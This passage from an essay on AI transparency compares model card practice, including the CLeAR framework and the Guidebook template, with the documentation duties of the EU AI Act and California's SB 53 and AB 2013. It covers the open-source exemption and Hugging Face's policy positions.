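Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2024), in *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, argue that documentation "should be mandatory" for anyone who creates, uses or sells datasets, models or AI systems. The paper's 13 authors include Mitchell, Ozoani's co-author on the Guidebook, but not Ozoani. No statement by Ozoani on compulsory documentation or on the EU and Californian laws has been found.

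They reason that documentation can make clear who is responsible for what a system does, so that others can stop a harm sooner and injured people have a basis for a legal claim. The framework's name stands for four qualities: comparable (readers can set one document beside another), legible (its intended readers understand it), actionable (they can use it to make decisions) and robust (someone keeps it up to date).

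Many of the authors helped design the main documentation tools, so their support is unsurprising. Still, they call documentation "necessary but not sufficient for accountability" and want policymakers to set up other ways of holding developers to account.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, and another for models. Among models, it directly regulates only general-purpose ones, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train and can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. Training a model with about a billion parameters typically takes about that much computation.

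Many models fall outside this definition. Hugging Face's *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide written with the Linux Foundation and Mozilla, gives the example of a speech transcription model that took ten times the threshold computation to train but is not general-purpose, because it does only one task. The school's message filter would fall outside for the same reason. A developer who fine-tunes somebody else's general-purpose model normally takes on the duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, the developer has to document only the changes.

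Hobbyists are probably outside the rules too, because the Act covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if they're free. The guide describes the exact boundary as an open question. Models developed solely for scientific research are exempt. The duties fall on a model's "provider". In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats the developer who uploads a model as the provider, not the website that hosts it, so Hugging Face isn't responsible for every model on the Hub.

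The European Commission's *Article 53*, the current text of the main provision, lists four duties. Providers of general-purpose models must:

- prepare technical documentation, including the results of evaluation, and give it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- give firms that build on the model enough information for "a good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations;
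- have a policy for complying with copyright law, including respect for authors who have opted out of AI training;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Only the training summary has to be public. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change these duties, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027.

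Providers can show that they meet the first two duties by following the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It includes a Model Documentation Form with fixed fields and suggested lengths, such as 20 words on architecture and 400 on the training process. Boxes beside each field indicate whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or firms building on the model. Signatories must keep the form up to date, and they normally have 14 days to answer further questions from those firms. Signing is voluntary. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta or Hugging Face.

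The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, require a provider to fix or recall it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Firms that build on a model can file a complaint against its provider. Voluntary model cards have no comparable enforcement. However, recall is a weaker threat after an open release because it cannot remove the copies people have already downloaded.

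### The open-source exemption

Ozoani's case concerns openly released models, and the providers of many such models are exempt from the duties most similar to writing a model card. Exempt providers do not have to prepare technical documentation for authorities or information for firms that build on the model. Those based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. All exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary.

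To qualify, as the European Commission explains in its guidelines, a provider must meet three conditions:

- The licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model.
- The provider does not make money from access to the model, whether through fees, advertising or the collection of personal data. Optional paid support is acceptable.
- The provider publishes the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use.

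Making a model free to download does not by itself exempt it. Hugging Face's 2025 guide gives OLMo 2 as an example of an exempt model and Llama 3-8B, which people can also download, as one that is not. A licence disqualifies a model if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires companies with many users to get separate permission. It may include narrow restrictions to protect safety or fundamental rights if they are proportionate to the risk. Developers can presumably discourage a particular use in the model card without endangering the exemption, since a card's advice is not a licence term.

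The third condition is the closest the Act comes to requiring a public card for open models. The Act mentions only "information on model usage", but the Commission interprets this to include at least the model's capabilities, its limitations and the kinds of input and output it handles. It also expects instructions for building the model into other software. The model card is the obvious place for this information. A provider that leaves the limitations section blank, as most developers on the Hub do, could lose the exemption.

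This is still far from the Guidebook's template. The guidelines are not legally binding, and they don't require a provider to test for limitations or describe them in any depth, so a sentence or two might be enough. A provider that lost the exemption would have to prepare documents for authorities and other firms, but it would not have to improve its public card.

The reasoning behind the exemption is also open to question. The Act's recitals, its opening explanatory notes, treat open models as highly transparent if their parameters, architecture and usage information are public. Yet the Commission accepts that an open release may reveal little about the training data or copyright compliance, and gives this as its reason for keeping those two duties. An open release need not reveal the developer's test results either. Outsiders can run their own tests on an open model, often more thoroughly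 than on a closed one, but they need money and skill to do so.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, roughly the most advanced ones. Under the Act, a model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. Besides the duties above, providers of all these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. In August 2025, Hugging Face's guide listed no open-source model in this category.

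### The law and the template side by side

The table compares the Guidebook's template with what a non-exempt provider must document under the EU rules. The last column lists readers only for the EU documentation, because anyone can read a model card on the Hub. The EU entries draw on the Code's form and on the minimum contents listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* (documentation for authorities) and the European Commission's *Annex XII* (documentation for firms building on the model).

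| Subject | Guidebook template | EU documentation | Readers of the EU version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and licence | Yes | Yes | Authorities and firms building on the model |
| Sources of training data | Yes | Yes | Authorities and firms; a summary for the public |
| Uses | Intended and out-of-scope | Intended or restricted | Authorities and firms |
| Training method | Yes | Yes | Authorities |
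| Environmental cost | Carbon emissions | Energy use | Authorities |
| Bias | In how the model behaves | Methods for detecting it in the training data | Authorities |
| Test results | Yes, broken down by group | Yes, with no breakdown required | Authorities |
| Limitations | Yes, with recommendations | Enough for "a good understanding" | Firms |
| Reasons for design choices | No | Yes | Authorities |
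| Copyright policy | No | Yes | None specified |
| Contact for the public | Yes | No | None |

The EU documentation and what Ozoani argued for overlap most on technical and administrative facts, which developers already document fairly often. They differ most on the subjects that Ozoani and her co-authors cared about. No part of the EU documentation requires separate results for different groups, which were the core of the 2018 proposal. Article 53 includes evaluation results in the technical documentation, but Annex XI requires details of them only for models with systemic risk, and the form has no field for evaluation results.

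The form also has no field for limitations. A provider could fill in every line without disclosing that its model performs badly in Spanish. A firm building on the model would have to suspect a problem before asking about it, though a signatory would then have to answer if the firm needed the information to understand the model.

The EU rules go further in one respect. Providers must explain to authorities how and why they made the main design choices, and the template has no heading for this.

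### California's public disclosures

California's two laws cover fewer subjects but require developers to make the information public. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. When they release such a model, they must publish a report on their website with the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way to contact them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They may include all of this in a model card. But the threshold is a thousand times the EU's for general-purpose models, so nearly every model on the Hub falls below it.

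The other law, AB 2013 (2024), has no size threshold. Developers who offer generative AI to Californians, even free of charge, must post a summary of the training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Both laws took effect on 1 January 2026, and neither has a general exemption for open-source models. The developer of a small, free image generator may therefore have no documentation duties under the EU's model rules but still have to post this summary for Californians. The developer would not, however, have to describe the model's limitations.

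### Where Hugging Face stands

Hugging Face has pressed for lighter duties on open developers and for more disclosure to the public. While the EU was negotiating the Act, the company, Creative Commons, GitHub and others asked lawmakers in a position paper to take better account of open and collaborative development. Hugging Face introduced the paper in *Open ML Considerations in the EU AI Act*. After the Act passed, the company's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* (2024) listed model cards among the tools that could help developers prepare. A card can hold the usage information that the exemption requires, but it does not replace a copyright policy, and the training summary has its own official template.

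The company gave its fullest views on documentation in *EU AI Act* (2025), its comments on the Code's third draft. It supported exempting open models without systemic risk from the form because it considered some of the requirements redundant for them. But it objected that providers would have to disclose energy use, certain evaluations and their handling of personal or prohibited data only to authorities. It argued that firms need this information to judge where they can safely use a model and what further tests to run, and called for "a stronger commitment to public disclosure". Under the final form, providers still report energy use and their measures for detecting unsuitable data only to authorities.

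These are the company's positions, and they suit its business, which depends on people sharing open models. They are compatible with Ozoani's case for public documentation, but she wrote about what developers should do rather than what the law should require.

### What compulsion adds and what it costs

Legal duties can burden small developers, and Hugging Face warned that a copyright policy is especially hard to write for a model that people will use in many countries. But the EU's thresholds already exempt most small developers. Training a model with 10²³ operations takes roughly 70,000 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed, which costs about $140,000 at $2 an hour. A developer with that budget can usually spare the short time needed to write a detailed card. Proper testing would cost more, but it would also provide most of the benefit.

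Documentation duties can also protect small developers. In *The EU's AI Act at One Year* (2025), Mozilla supports the rules because they stop large AI companies from leaving all the checking to the smaller firms that build on their models. A small firm can rarely persuade a large supplier to reveal a model's weaknesses, but it can now complain to the AI Office.

Box-ticking is a more serious concern. A form with fixed fields makes documents easier to compare than the inconsistent cards on the Hub, but also easier to complete without much thought. The Commission plans to focus on whether companies that have signed the Code follow it, which gives them good reason to fill in every field and less reason to go beyond the form. The AI Office can counter this by testing models itself instead of only reading what providers send.

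Confidentiality involves a similar trade-off. A company may tell a regulator things it would never publish, such as why it chose certain data, and the regulator can then ask better questions. But Winecoff and Bogen point out that even complete documentation may never reach the people who need it. They also expect documents written for regulators to lack the practical details that other firms need. The EU partly addresses this second concern by requiring separate information for firms that build on a model.

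Article 53 gives much less information to people affected by a model, who were among the intended readers of the original model cards. A rejected job applicant, for example, has no right under it to see the technical documentation or the information given to the firm that built the hiring software.
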